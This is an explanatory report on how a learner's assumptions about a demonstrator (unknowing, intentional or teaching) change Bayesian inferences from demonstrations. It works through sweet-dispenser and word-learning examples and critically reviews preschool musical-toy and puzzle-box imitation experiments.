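# How a learner's assumptions about a demonstrator change what demonstrations teach

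## How a demonstration becomes evidence

Learning from demonstration means gaining knowledge or skill by watching someone else act. Children learn to use tools, toys and household machines this way, and developmental psychologists have long studied which parts of a demonstration children copy and which they leave out. Engineers also train robots and other machines on demonstrations, mainly by two methods. In behaviour cloning, the machine learns to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation, and does the same. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine infers from the behaviour what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and can then pursue that aim by other means. Both children and machines can draw quite different conclusions from the same movements, depending on why they assume the demonstrator chose them.

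Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) give an example in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*. (Ostension means signals, such as eye contact or calling a child by name, that mark an action as meant for the watcher.) Someone at a sweet dispenser says "Hey, watch this!", taps the top of the machine and turns a dial, and a sweet drops out. A four-year-old who gets the next turn will typically tap and then turn the dial, although tapping seems unlikely to release a sweet. The child has seen the two actions only together, so the child cannot tell from the sweet alone whether the tap was needed. The child's assumptions about the person might settle the question. Someone fiddling with an unfamiliar machine could easily have added a useless tap. Someone who knew the machine would have had less reason to add one, and someone showing a child how it works would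 have had less reason still.

### Bayes' rule with a demonstrator in it

The learner here has several hypotheses: the tap alone releases the sweet, the dial alone does, or the sweet appears only after a tap and then a turn of the dial. Before watching, the learner gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. After watching, the learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each, called its posterior. To do this, the learner multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed events if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Probability shifts toward the hypotheses under which the events were more likely.

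When the events include something a person did, they have two parts: the action sequence a and the outcome e. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, write the rule for a hypothesis h as follows, where ∝ means "in proportion to" and stands in for the rescaling:

p(h|a,e) ∝ p(e|h,a) p(a|h) p(h)

The prior, p(h), represents what the learner already believes about machines. A learner who thinks that tapping a lid rarely releases anything starts with a low p(h) for any hypothesis that involves the tap. The factor p(e|h,a) describes the physical world. It is the probability of the outcome e if h is true and the demonstrator does a. Most models in this area assume that a true cause always works, so this factor is 1 when h predicts the outcome and 0 when it does not. Under that assumption, if a sweet appeared after the demonstrator used only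 the dial, the learner could rule out every hypothesis in which the tap is necessary.

The remaining factor, p(a|h), is the demonstrator model. It is a claim about psychology, namely how likely this person was to choose this action in a world where h is true. Most theories of learning leave it out, and in one situation that does no harm. Suppose the demonstrator picks at random from N possible actions. Then p(a|h) is 1/N for every hypothesis, and the rule with its rescaling written out becomes

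p(h|a,e) = [p(e|h,a) × 1/N × p(h)] ÷ [sum over all hypotheses h′ of p(e|h′,a) × 1/N × p(h′)]

The same 1/N appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore say that the factor for a random demonstrator "can be ignored".

The cancellation requires only that p(a|h) be equal across hypotheses, so it can occur even when the demonstrator favours some actions over others. An action is informative about the truth only to the extent that the truth influenced the demonstrator's choice. For example, a man who habitually taps every machine he meets is not acting randomly, but his tap is as uninformative as a random action because he would have tapped whether or not tapping did anything.

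In the same rule, h can also be a candidate reward function, a numerical description of what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. The learner then infers goals from behaviour, which is the idea behind much of IRL. Behaviour cloning has no h of this kind. The machine learns which actions tend to accompany which observations, without inferring why.

### Three kinds of demonstrator

*Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) illustrates the main assumptions a learner can make about a demonstrator with a search for good coffee in Paris. The searcher sees three people each buy a cup at a different café. The first is a tourist in a baseball cap, who probably walked in at random, so his purchase is almost no evidence about the coffee. The second, Véronique, lives in the searcher's neighbourhood and buys hers some distance from home. She may have gone out of her way for the coffee,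 or she may have been short of time. The third, Madeleine, is another neighbour, who catches the searcher's eye and nods at the cup. Her nod is a message, so her café is the best bet, though she could have terrible taste.

Tecwyn and colleagues describe three demonstrator models that correspond roughly to these customers. An unknowing demonstrator ("naive" in some papers) acts without regard to what works, so p(a|h) = 1/N, where N is the number of possible actions. An intentional demonstrator knows what works, wants the outcome, and chooses at random among the actions that produce it. E(h) is the set of actions that would succeed if h were true, and |E(h)| is the number of actions in that set. Each action in the set has probability p(a|h) = 1/|E(h)|, which is higher when fewer actions would succeed, and any action outside the set has probability zero.

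A pedagogical demonstrator is a teacher, someone who knows the truth and chooses actions to lead the learner to it. In the model, the teacher picks an action in proportion to the probability that the learner would afterwards give to the true hypothesis:

p_teacher(a|h) ∝ p_learner(h|a,e)

This definition is circular because the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, which in turn depends on how the teacher chooses. The usual approach is to start with a learner who assumes nothing about teaching, work out what a teacher would show that learner, and then let the learner take those choices into account. This round of reasoning can then be repeated.

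### The same actions, three conclusions

A worked example shows how much the choice of model matters. The arithmetic is original to this report, but Shafto, Goodman and Frank get the same first three results for a similar puzzle, in which Bob presses two buttons on a box at once and a light comes on.

Let A be the tap and B the dial. The learner considers three hypotheses, "A", "B" and "A then B", and gives each a prior of 1/3. The demonstrator can do A alone, B alone, or A followed by B, written AB. An unnecessary action does no harm, so AB produces a sweet under all three hypotheses. The learner sees AB and then a sweet. Since the sweet is equally likely under every hypothesis and the priors are equal, the posterior depends only on p(AB|h), the probability that the demonstrator would do AB if hypothesis h were true.

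An unknowing demonstrator does AB a third of the time regardless of which hypothesis is true. Seeing AB therefore leaves the three hypotheses equally likely, and the probability that both actions are necessary remains 1/3.

If only A matters, an intentional demonstrator can get a sweet by doing A or AB, and if only B matters, by doing B or AB, so p(AB|h) is 1/2 in each case. If both matter, AB is the only way to get the sweet, so p(AB|h) is 1. With equal priors, the posterior for "A then B" is 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1), which is 1/2.

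In the first version of this calculation, the pedagogical demonstrator, or teacher, shows only successes. If the teacher knows that A alone works, showing A followed by a sweet would give an unassuming learner a belief of 1 in the true hypothesis, while showing AB would give a belief of 1/3. The teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to the belief it would produce, and so shows AB with probability (1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. The same holds if B alone works. If both matter, AB is the only success the teacher can show, so its probability is 1. A learner who sees AB succeed and reasons this way gives "A then B" a probability of 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1) = 2/3.

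A second round starts from this better-informed learner, who now assigns "A" a probability of only 1/6 on seeing AB. The teacher who knows that A alone works becomes even less likely to show AB, with a probability of 1/7, and the learner's belief that both actions matter rises to 7/9. After n rounds, that belief has a probability of 1 − 2/(3(n+1)). It approaches certainty, as Shafto, Goodman and Frank note for Bob's buttons, but takes thirteen rounds to pass 95 per cent.

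| Assumed demonstrator | p(AB) if only A matters | p(AB) if only B matters | p(AB) if both matter | Learner's belief that both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Intentional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pedagogical, successes only, one round | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pedagogical, successes only, two rounds | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1 | 7/9 |
| Pedagogical, failures allowed, one round | 2/11 | 2/11 | 1/4 | 11/27 |

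Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) give the fullest treatment of the circle in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. They look for the point at which further rounds change nothing. They do not claim that anyone reasons through the rounds one by one; a mental process with no explicit back-and-forth might reach the same answer. Their model also includes an exponent α on the learner's belief, which sets how strongly the teacher favors the best demonstration. At α = 1, the value they use throughout, the teacher chooses demonstrations in proportion to that belief, as above. With α = 2, a single round gives 5/6 in the sweet example. With α = 0, the teacher chooses evenly among all the demonstrations consistent with the truth, and if those are all successes, the result is 1/2, the figure for an intentional demonstrator.

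The choice of starting point also matters, because the equations can have more than one solution. When a teacher can show only positive examples, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths start from someone who picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis. In the sweet example, that is the intentional demonstrator, and starting there would make the first-round figure 5/7 instead of 2/3. Such changes alter the exact numbers but not the order of the three demonstrators. When one of these models closely fits a set of data, the fit depends partly on choices like this.

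### What else could the demonstrator have done?

The last row of the table is surprising. It comes from letting the teacher show failures, such as turning the dial alone while nothing happens. Suppose both actions are necessary. A failed A would rule out "A" and leave the unassuming learner with a belief of 1/2 in the truth, and a failed B would work equally well. A successful AB leaves that learner at 1/3. The teacher therefore shows AB with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 1/4, whereas before AB was the only option. If only A matters, the options are a successful A (belief 1), a failed B (1/2) and a successful AB (1/3), so the probability of AB is 2/11. The learner who sees AB succeed ends with a belief of 11/27, or about 0.41, that both actions matter.

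That is less than the 1/2 for an intentional demonstrator who only wanted a sweet, and with more rounds the figure levels off at about 0.44. The teacher is as knowledgeable and helpful as before, but now has better ways to convey that both actions matter. With time for two demonstrations, a teacher could settle the matter by showing A failing and B failing. The learner has to take into account that the teacher didn't do this. The example is a reason to be wary of the general claim that people learn more from teachers. In the model, they learn more when the demonstration they saw is the one that a teacher of the true hypothesis, and few others, would have picked.

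What a learner infers from an intentional demonstrator also depends on which actions are possible, even if the demonstrator's motives and the actions the learner sees stay the same. If a rod joined the lid to the dial, so that nobody could tap without turning, AB would be the only possible action under every hypothesis, and the learner's probability for "A then B" would return to 1/3, whatever the demonstrator knew or wanted. Without the rod, if the demonstrator could also do the two actions in reverse order, there would be three ways to succeed when only one action matters but still only one when the order "A then B" is essential, so the posterior for "A then B" would rise from 1/2 to 3/5.

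A learner may also assume that the demonstrator avoids unnecessary effort. The intentional demonstrator defined above is indifferent between one step and two, which is odd for a person who only wants a sweet. The model in *Cause and Intent* (Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2009), on which Bob's box was based, penalizes each action, so a demonstrator needs a reason to add a step. Suppose someone who can get the sweet in one step is three times as likely to do so as to add a second. Then p(AB|h) is 1/4 when only one action matters, and the learner's belief in "A then B" comes to 2/3, the same as for a teacher after one round. A learner who copies both actions may therefore believe that the demonstrator was teaching, or only that the demonstrator dislikes wasted effort. Copying alone is poor evidence for either belief, so an experiment has to vary the demonstrator to tell them apart.

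### Where the idea came from

The demonstrator model grew out of an older question in learning theory about how a learner's examples are chosen. Shafto, Goodman and Frank go back to Gold's 1967 proof that no learner could acquire a language from examples if the range of possible languages is broad enough. Gold allowed an adversary to choose the sentences the learner hears. Two years later Horning assumed they were chosen at random, which made the problem considerably easier.

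Work on concepts and word meanings later distinguished two kinds of random selection, a distinction Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths trace to Tenenbaum's research around 1999. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random from everything in view and then correctly labels it as a "cat" or not a cat, so each of n objects has probability 1/n of being picked, whatever the word means. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the cats alone, so each cat has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of things the word covers. Weak sampling corresponds to the unknowing demonstrator and strong sampling to the intentional one, with examples in place of actions.

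Strong sampling favours narrow meanings, and more strongly with each example. Suppose ten dogs are in view, two of them dalmatians, and a speaker points to a dalmatian three times, each time saying an unfamiliar word. Under strong sampling, the speaker chooses at random among the things the word covers. If the same dog can be chosen more than once, each example is five times as probable if the word means "dalmatian" as if it means "dog", so three examples favour "dalmatian" by 125 to 1. Three dalmatians in a row would be a "suspicious coincidence", a phrase Xu and Tenenbaum made familiar, if the word meant any dog. Under weak sampling the ratio stays at 1 to 1, because the speaker chose the dogs without regard to the word's meaning.

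In 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether it matters to people who chooses the examples of a new word. In one condition a knowledgeable teacher chose them, and in the other a learner who did not know the word did. *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, a later paper on evidence that people choose for one another, points out that the examples matched across the two conditions. Learners inferred a narrow meaning when the teacher had chosen the examples and a broader one when the ignorant learner had. Since only the source differed, the result is hard to explain without something like p(a|h).

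The inference is less robust than the arithmetic suggests. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults meet a new word across separate situations, each time with a dalmatian, and found little sign of the suspicious-coincidence effect. The adults leaned towards the broader meaning, and five dalmatians had no more effect than three. One possible reason is that learners do not treat examples spread over separate occasions as a single sample that somebody chose, though the experiment does not establish this.

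Infants seem to attend to how a sample was produced. In one study that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe, a person who was either blindfolded or able to see drew balls from a bin. Improbable draws surprised the infants when the person was blindfolded, but relatively little when the person could see, presumably because a sighted person might prefer the rare colour. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested what infants conclude from such draws. Davis and Marcus (2014) summarise the design in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*. Fifteen-month-olds saw a box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out three blue balls, squeezed each to make it squeak, then handed over a yellow ball that made no sound. When three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80 per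 cent of the infants squeezed the yellow one, compared with 33 per cent when three quarters were yellow.

Strong sampling, in which the experimenter picks at random from only the squeaky balls, accounts for the gap. If balls of both colours squeaked, three blues in a row would have a probability of about 27 in 64 in the mostly blue box but only about 1 in 64 in the mostly yellow one. A run of blue from the mostly yellow box suggests that yellow balls do not squeak, so squeezing one looks pointless. When Gweon and colleagues varied the visible cues to how the experimenter was choosing, the infants' generalisations shifted with those cues. Without any cues, the generalisations followed the pattern of strong sampling.

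A teacher looks for examples that are useful as well as true, which neither sort of random sampling describes. Shafto and Goodman modelled this choice in a 2008 conference paper and developed the model in a 2014 article with Griffiths. In their test, the rectangle game, a player acting as teacher conveys the position of a hidden rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. Points at opposite corners identify the rectangle, whereas points near the middle are equally true but much less helpful. When eighteen undergraduates played teacher, 87 per cent of their inside points fell in the corners and 97 per cent of their outside points lay close to the boundary, after correction for area. Random choice would have scattered both evenly.

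The learners' responses in the game also fit the model. Students who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points near its corners, whether they had just played teacher (eighteen students) or had not (twenty-six). Another twenty-nine, who learned without a teacher, showed no reliable tendency to do so. This comparison has a weakness, though, because those twenty-nine had chosen their own points by clicking on the board. The groups therefore differed in the evidence they saw as well as in what they believed about its source.

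What people learn from examples can sometimes be explained without assuming a teacher. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, a later paper on how adults generalise from varied examples, treats the difference between strong and helpful sampling as unimportant for that effect, although it changes people's conclusions in some other tasks. To show that teaching itself makes a difference, an experimenter has to hold the actions and outcomes fixed and change only what the learner believes about the person performing them.

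## A musical toy shown by a novice and by a teacher

In 2011, Buchsbaum and colleagues tested preschool children with a toy that plays music. An experimenter performed five short sequences of actions on the toy, and music followed some of them. She told one group of children that she had never played with the toy, and another that she knew how it worked and would show them. When the children had a turn, seven in the first group performed only the last two actions of a successful sequence, and none in the second group did.

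The repetition is as important to the design as the change of demonstrator. In most earlier studies of imitation, children saw only one way of getting a result, often on a puzzle box. They could guess how some of its parts worked, for instance that a bolt held nothing in place. The experimenters could not measure those guesses, so they could not calculate what a sensible child should copy. With repeated demonstrations, they know how strong the evidence is that children receive. Buchsbaum and colleagues give the example of someone who wipes her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. A child who watches her make one sandwich might think the wiping is part of the recipe. After several sandwiches, the child might notice that she always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands.

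### Which sequences could be causes

Each letter stands for one action, so ABC might be knock, stretch, roll, and a plus sign means that music followed. The model's candidate causes are the whole sequences the child saw and the endings of those sequences. For ABC+, the candidates are ABC, BC and C. An opening such as AB is not a candidate, presumably because the music would then have started before C.

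A toy may have more than one way to make it play, so a hypothesis is a set of up to five candidates. As in the sweet example, a true cause always works. Here it also works at the end of a longer sequence, so if BC is a cause, ABC and DBC both produce music. The demonstrations therefore only eliminate hypotheses and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

The prior combines two expectations that earlier research attributes to children. One is that an effect usually has one cause and not many. The other is that adults rarely perform pointless actions, so a longer stretch of what the adult did is more likely to be the cause. The model gives each candidate sequence a its own probability of being a true cause:

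p_a = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−L × (|a| − 2))]

The number of actions in the sequence is |a|. The parameter p sets how common causes are, and p_a equals p for a two-action sequence because the exponent is zero. Each extra action multiplies the odds that a sequence is a cause by exp(L), where L is the length parameter, so length makes no difference at L = 0. (The paper's symbol for L is β, which in work on inverse reinforcement learning usually measures how rational a demonstrator is.)

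The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and L = 1.4. With these values, a two-action sequence has odds of 1 to 9. Adding a third action multiplies the odds by about four, and removing an action divides them by about four. The probabilities are therefore about 0.31 for three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.027 for one.

The prior for a whole hypothesis is the product of p_a for each candidate in the set and 1 − p_a for each candidate left out. Suppose the candidates are ABC, DBC, BC and C. The hypothesis that BC is the only cause has a prior of 0.10 × 0.689 × 0.689 × 0.973, or about 0.046. The hypothesis that ABC and DBC are the only causes has a prior of 0.311 × 0.311 × 0.90 × 0.973, or about 0.085.

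### Two demonstrations worked through

Now suppose a child sees ABC+ and then DBC+. The four candidates make sixteen possible sets, and the observations leave thirteen of them. They rule out the empty set, the set containing only ABC, and the set containing only DBC, because each leaves at least one burst of music unexplained.

To predict what the child will do, the model needs a rule that turns beliefs into actions. A child who knew the set of causes would pick one of them at random. A child who is unsure averages over the surviving sets, giving each a weight equal to its posterior probability:

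p(a|d) = sum over all h of p(a|h) × p(h|d)

In this formula, d is everything the child has seen, and p(a|h) is the probability that the child, not the demonstrator, chooses sequence a from the set h. This probability is 1/|h| for each sequence in the set, where |h| is the number of sequences in it. The table shows how the choice probabilities follow from the published equations.

| Set of true causes | Posterior | Adds to ABC | Adds to DBC | Adds to BC | Adds to C |
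|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DBC | 0.405 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0 | 0 |
| BC only | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| ABC and BC | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| DBC and BC | 0.100 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| C only | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| ABC, DBC and BC | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| The seven sets with C and something else | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Probability of performing it | | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

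BC gets the highest probability, although the child has never seen it performed alone. BC can explain both bursts of music as a single cause, while three-action causes would require two, ABC and DBC. That pair is still the most likely set of causes, but its probability is split between two sequences, while all the probability of "BC only" goes to BC. C alone would also explain both bursts, but the length parameter gives one-action causes a low prior probability. With a uniform prior (p = 0.5 and L = 0), BC and C tie at 0.28, and ABC and DBC get 0.21 each.

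If DBC produces no music, that one failure can be more informative than several successes. A true cause always works, so the failure rules out DBC, BC and C, and only ABC can explain the first demonstration. The model then gives ABC a probability of 1 under either prior.

The model assumes that children act on their best guesses about the causes, in rough proportion to how probable each guess is. This is a substantial assumption, because a child who wanted music as reliably as possible would copy a full sequence every time, whatever the child believed about BC. ABC has already produced music, so it will do so again under every surviving hypothesis, while BC on its own would work with a probability of only about 0.59. Buchsbaum and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that similar rules have predicted the choices of children and adults in other causal tasks.

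### Three patterns of evidence from a novice

The first experiment tested the part of the model that concerns evidence alone. It included 81 children with an average age of 54 months, in three groups of 27. The experimenter brought out one of two toys, a blue ball with rubbery bumps or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. She said that it played music but that she didn't know how to make it go, and suggested that they "could try some things". She then performed five sequences of three actions, each twice, naming the actions as she went. She acted pleased and surprised when music played, and disappointed when it didn't. Buchsbaum (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure in Social, Statistical and Imagined Contexts*, points out that this was demanding for the children, who saw thirty similar actions and ten outcomes before their turn.

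The groups saw different patterns of evidence. In the ABC pattern, the same full sequence preceded the music each time. In the BC pattern, the first action of the successful sequences changed but the last two did not. The C pattern used the same actions as the BC pattern, but all five sequences produced music. Each action appeared equally often in each position across the three patterns, so the children could not have told the patterns apart by counting single actions.

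The experimenters then gave the child the toy and recorded the child's actions up to and including the first C. A hidden remote control always set off the music at that point, which ended the trial. Buchsbaum and colleagues scored a copy of any successful three-action sequence as a triplet, BC alone as a double, C alone as a single, and anything else as "other". The last row of the table is from the second experiment.

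| Demonstrator and pattern | Sequences shown (+ means music) | Triplet | Double | Single | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ABC | ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Novice, BC | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Novice, C | ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Teacher, BC | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the ABC pattern, the failures of DEC and EDC rule out C, leaving only ABC and BC as possible causes. Under the equations, a triplet has a probability of 0.78 and a double 0.22. In the BC pattern, the failures again rule out C. Either BC is a cause, or ABC, DBC and EBC are three separate causes. The probabilities are 0.51 for a triplet and 0.49 for a double, in line with the paper's description, "roughly equally likely".

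The children shifted in the same direction. After the ABC pattern, twenty copied a triplet and one performed a double, while after the BC pattern, ten copied a triplet and seven performed a double. If the evidence had made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would have been below 1 in 20. A child who treated every successful action as necessary would have copied a triplet in both cases.

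The BC pattern is also more confusing than the ABC pattern, since three different sequences work, and a confused child might leave out an action by accident. But accidents don't easily explain the results for the C pattern, whose actions were just as varied. Eight children who saw the C pattern performed C alone and none performed BC alone, while no child who saw the BC pattern performed C alone. The children seem to have shortened the sequence to fit the outcomes they had seen, although eight of the 27 who saw the C pattern still copied a full triplet.

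This comparison is the stronger half of the study because the three groups heard the same script and differed only in the evidence. Its main weakness is the "other" column, which Buchsbaum and colleagues describe as a mixture of exploration, such as BEC after the BC pattern, and real mistakes, such as copying ADC, which had failed. They report a trend towards more of these responses after the BC and C patterns than after the ABC pattern, and connect it with earlier findings that children explore more when the cause is unclear. That explanation is plausible, but their model of imitation has no term for exploring.

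The fitted value of the length parameter can also be interpreted in more than one way. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a belief that adults do not waste actions. Children might have noticed that the novice always did three things and concluded that she knew at least that much. If so, they saw the novice as partly knowledgeable, and p(h), which is supposed to describe only the toy, also includes an assumption about the demonstrator. A belief that such toys need complicated handling would produce the same value, and the fit cannot distinguish between the two beliefs.

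### The same pattern from a teacher

In the second experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues showed the BC pattern to another 27 children, with an average age of 52 months. This time the experimenter said that the toy was hers and that she would show them how it worked, including "some things that make it play music" and some that didn't. She presented each outcome as one she had expected ("See? No music").

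The pedagogical model predicts more triplets here. A teacher who knew that BC was sufficient could have performed BC by itself, which would have shown this more directly than adding a different first action each time. A learner who trusts the teacher to choose well therefore takes the persistent third action as a sign that it matters. As with the tap and the dial, this inference is weak if the child thinks the teacher could choose only among the longer sequences.

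The triplet interpretation is rather odd, though. It requires a first action before B and C, but any of three actions, including knock and flip, would do. A child could hold this as one simple rule, "do something first, then B, then C". The model can represent it only as three separate causes, and it assigns lower probability to explanations with more causes. It may therefore underestimate how natural the triplet interpretation was, even for children who watched the novice.

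With the teacher, 14 children copied a triplet, none performed a double, and 13 did something else. With the novice, 10 children copied a triplet and 7 performed a double. If the demonstrator had made no difference, the chance of such a large change in the split between triplets and doubles would have been below 1 in 100. Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that children are more likely to overimitate when a teacher presents the same actions, and that this is a rational response to being taught. They call their study the first to show the effect with exactly the same actions.

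They also use it to explain why earlier studies of overimitation disagreed. It was unclear in those studies whether the demonstrators were teaching, and some may have looked or pointed in ways that children took for teaching.

### How much the contrast can support

Nearly all of the effect is in the drop in doubles, from seven children with the novice to none with the teacher. Fisher's exact test, which the authors used, gives about a 1 per cent chance of a difference at least that large if the demonstrator had no influence. Triplets rose from 37 per cent of all 27 children in the novice group to 52 per cent of all 27 in the teacher group, but the corresponding chance for that difference is about 41 per cent. The data thus support the claim that children stopped shortening the sequence when a teacher had shown it much more strongly than the claim that more children copied all of it.

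Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues later wrote in *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (2012) that "almost all" of the children in the teacher group reproduced a complete sequence of three actions. This is true only if the thirteen "other" responses are left out. The 2011 paper reports those responses but does not analyse them separately for the teacher group. If two of those thirteen children had performed BC instead, the split would have been 14 and 2, and the chance of a difference that large would have risen to about 12 per cent, above the conventional limit of 5 per cent.

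The comparison also spans two experiments, so the experimenters did not randomly assign children to the novice or the teacher. The children who watched the novice came from the first experiment, and those who watched the teacher were a new sample. Both samples came from preschools and a science museum, and their ages were similar. The experimenters excluded 18 of 99 children from the first experiment and 11 of 38 from the second, mostly for reasons such as equipment faults, procedural errors or a child who wouldn't try the toy. None of this points to a particular bias, but random assignment would have removed the doubt, and the paper does not discuss the issue.

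A larger problem is that the two scripts differ in more than the demonstrator's knowledge. The novice proposed trying things together, reacted with surprise, and asked the child what they could hear, while the teacher gave a lesson. A child who has just watched an adult experiment may feel free to experiment too. Leaving out the first action is an obvious thing to try, and the child could do so without inferring anything about how the adult chose her actions. One reason to doubt this explanation is that if the novice's script had only encouraged exploration, "other" responses should have been more common in her group, but they were slightly less common, at ten against thirteen.

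The way an adult addresses a child can also affect copying. *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?* reports that eighteen-month-olds copied more of an adult's actions when the adult addressed them directly than when they only observed. Being addressed directly cannot be the whole explanation for the toy experiments, because both demonstrators talked to the child throughout. But "See?" is a prompt to pay attention in a way that "Do you hear anything?" is not, and closer attention to the teacher could by itself make a child more likely to copy every step.

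Even if the children responded to their beliefs about the adult, the experiment cannot identify which belief was responsible. The teacher was both knowledgeable and helpful, while the novice claimed no knowledge and did not offer to teach. Including a demonstrator who knew how the toy worked but was only playing music for herself would have separated the effects of knowledge and helpfulness. However, the BC pattern is unsuitable for such a test because it includes two failures. An intentional demonstrator, who chooses only among actions that work, would never have performed them, whereas a teacher has a reason to show failures, and this teacher announced that she would.

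Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that each child gave only one response. The model assigns probabilities to actions, and the groups divided their responses in roughly those proportions. Ten triplets and seven doubles could come from seventeen children who were each undecided, or from ten who were sure that all three actions mattered and seven who were sure that two were enough. Only repeated turns from the same child could show whether individual children weigh hypotheses as the model does.

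### What the model's fit adds

The model's predictions correlate highly with the children's behaviour, at 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second. The first correlation uses nine proportions, one for each of three kinds of response to each of three patterns, and was calculated after a search for the best-fitting values of p and the length parameter. The proportions are not independent, because a child who performs a triplet cannot also count towards the doubles.

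The second correlation uses only four proportions, the triplets and doubles for each demonstrator. The researchers kept the parameter values from the first experiment, which they count in the model's favour. This does guard against tuning the model to the new data, but two of the four proportions came from the novice group, whose behaviour had already helped to set those values, so only the teacher group provided new information.

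A correlation is also a weak test here, because a model can score highly by predicting the right direction of change even if it gets the size badly wrong. Among children who performed either a triplet or a double, the share who performed triplets rose from 59 per cent with the novice to 100 per cent with the teacher. A model that predicted a rise from 51 per cent to only 60 would still have a correlation above 0.99 with the four observed proportions. The figure of 0.99 therefore shows that the pedagogical model predicted a shift towards triplets, but gives almost no evidence that it predicted the size of that shift correctly.

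The model's fit also covers only some of the children. After the BC pattern, the model assigns zero probability to anything except a triplet or BC, but 23 of the 54 children who saw that pattern did something else.

### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the contrast between the novice and the teacher. *Can toddlers learn causal action sequences?*, by Tecwyn, Mahbub and colleagues, is the nearest follow-up on learning from evidence alone, and gives preliminary results from a box that dispenses stickers. In the first experiment, with 142 toddlers and preschoolers so far, children saw evidence that two actions in sequence were necessary. Older children performed the sequence more often than younger ones. A second experiment, with 42 one- and two-year-olds so far, was testing whether they behave differently when the evidence shows that the second action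 is enough. The results suggest that the ability to infer causes from sequences develops over early childhood. In the musical-toy experiments, by contrast, older and younger preschoolers did not differ reliably.

Studies of whether teaching cues increase copying have had mixed results. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* reviews several. In one, 14-month-olds were more likely to copy an odd action, touching an object with the head, when the adult demonstrating it communicated with them. In another, five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult behaved like a teacher. The five-year-olds were close in age to the children who played with the musical toy, so a teacher's influence on preschoolers probably depends on the task as well as the script. Later puzzle-box experiments use a simpler sequence of two actions that ends in a reward. Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues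 tested preschoolers and monkeys in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, and Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum tested toddlers.

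## A two-action puzzle box given to preschoolers, toddlers and capuchins

The musical-toy experiments compared a novice with a teacher but had no intentional demonstrator. A later task adds one. An adult performs two actions, A and then B (spinning a dial and then pulling a lever, for example), and a puzzle box releases a reward. The adult plays an unknowing, intentional or pedagogical demonstrator. The adult performs A sometimes on the box that releases the reward and sometimes on a separate box beside it, where A looks unlikely to do anything.

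In *Children, but not capuchins*, Buchsbaum and colleagues gave this task to 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. Tecwyn and colleagues gave it to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. Both studies mainly tested whether a learner would copy A from the separate box more often when the demonstrator was teaching.

### How the adults played their parts

In the procedure Tecwyn and colleagues describe, the toddler sat about a metre from the box while the demonstrator was supposedly still getting ready. The unknowing demonstrator faced sideways, pretended to read a clipboard, and did A and B without looking at the child, the box or the sticker that came out. The intentional demonstrator faced the child without making eye contact, watched the box while doing A and B, then picked up the sticker and looked at it. The pedagogical demonstrator made eye contact, tapped the top of the box,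 called the child by name and said to look, then glanced between the child and the box while doing A and B.

Every demonstrator repeated the actions until the child had attended to two demonstrations, which partly addresses the concern about attention in the musical toy experiment. The researchers also assigned toddlers to the three demonstrators at random. But the script may have blurred the differences between demonstrators, because all of them, including the two who had ignored the child, finished by cheerfully offering the child a turn and the stickers. A toddler could have taken this to mean that the adult had been acting for the child's benefit all along.

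The demonstrator then left the room, and the child could activate the box up to five times. An experimenter released a sticker by remote control whenever the child touched B, even if the child skipped A.

### Preschoolers and capuchins

According to a 2020 summary by Tecwyn and colleagues, the preschoolers performed both actions on 67 per cent of their activations. The children copied both actions faithfully after a pedagogical demonstration, even when A was on the separate box, but were less likely to copy A from the separate box after an intentional demonstration. Both demonstrators watched what they were doing and got the sticker, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of teaching than comparing the novice with the teacher did.

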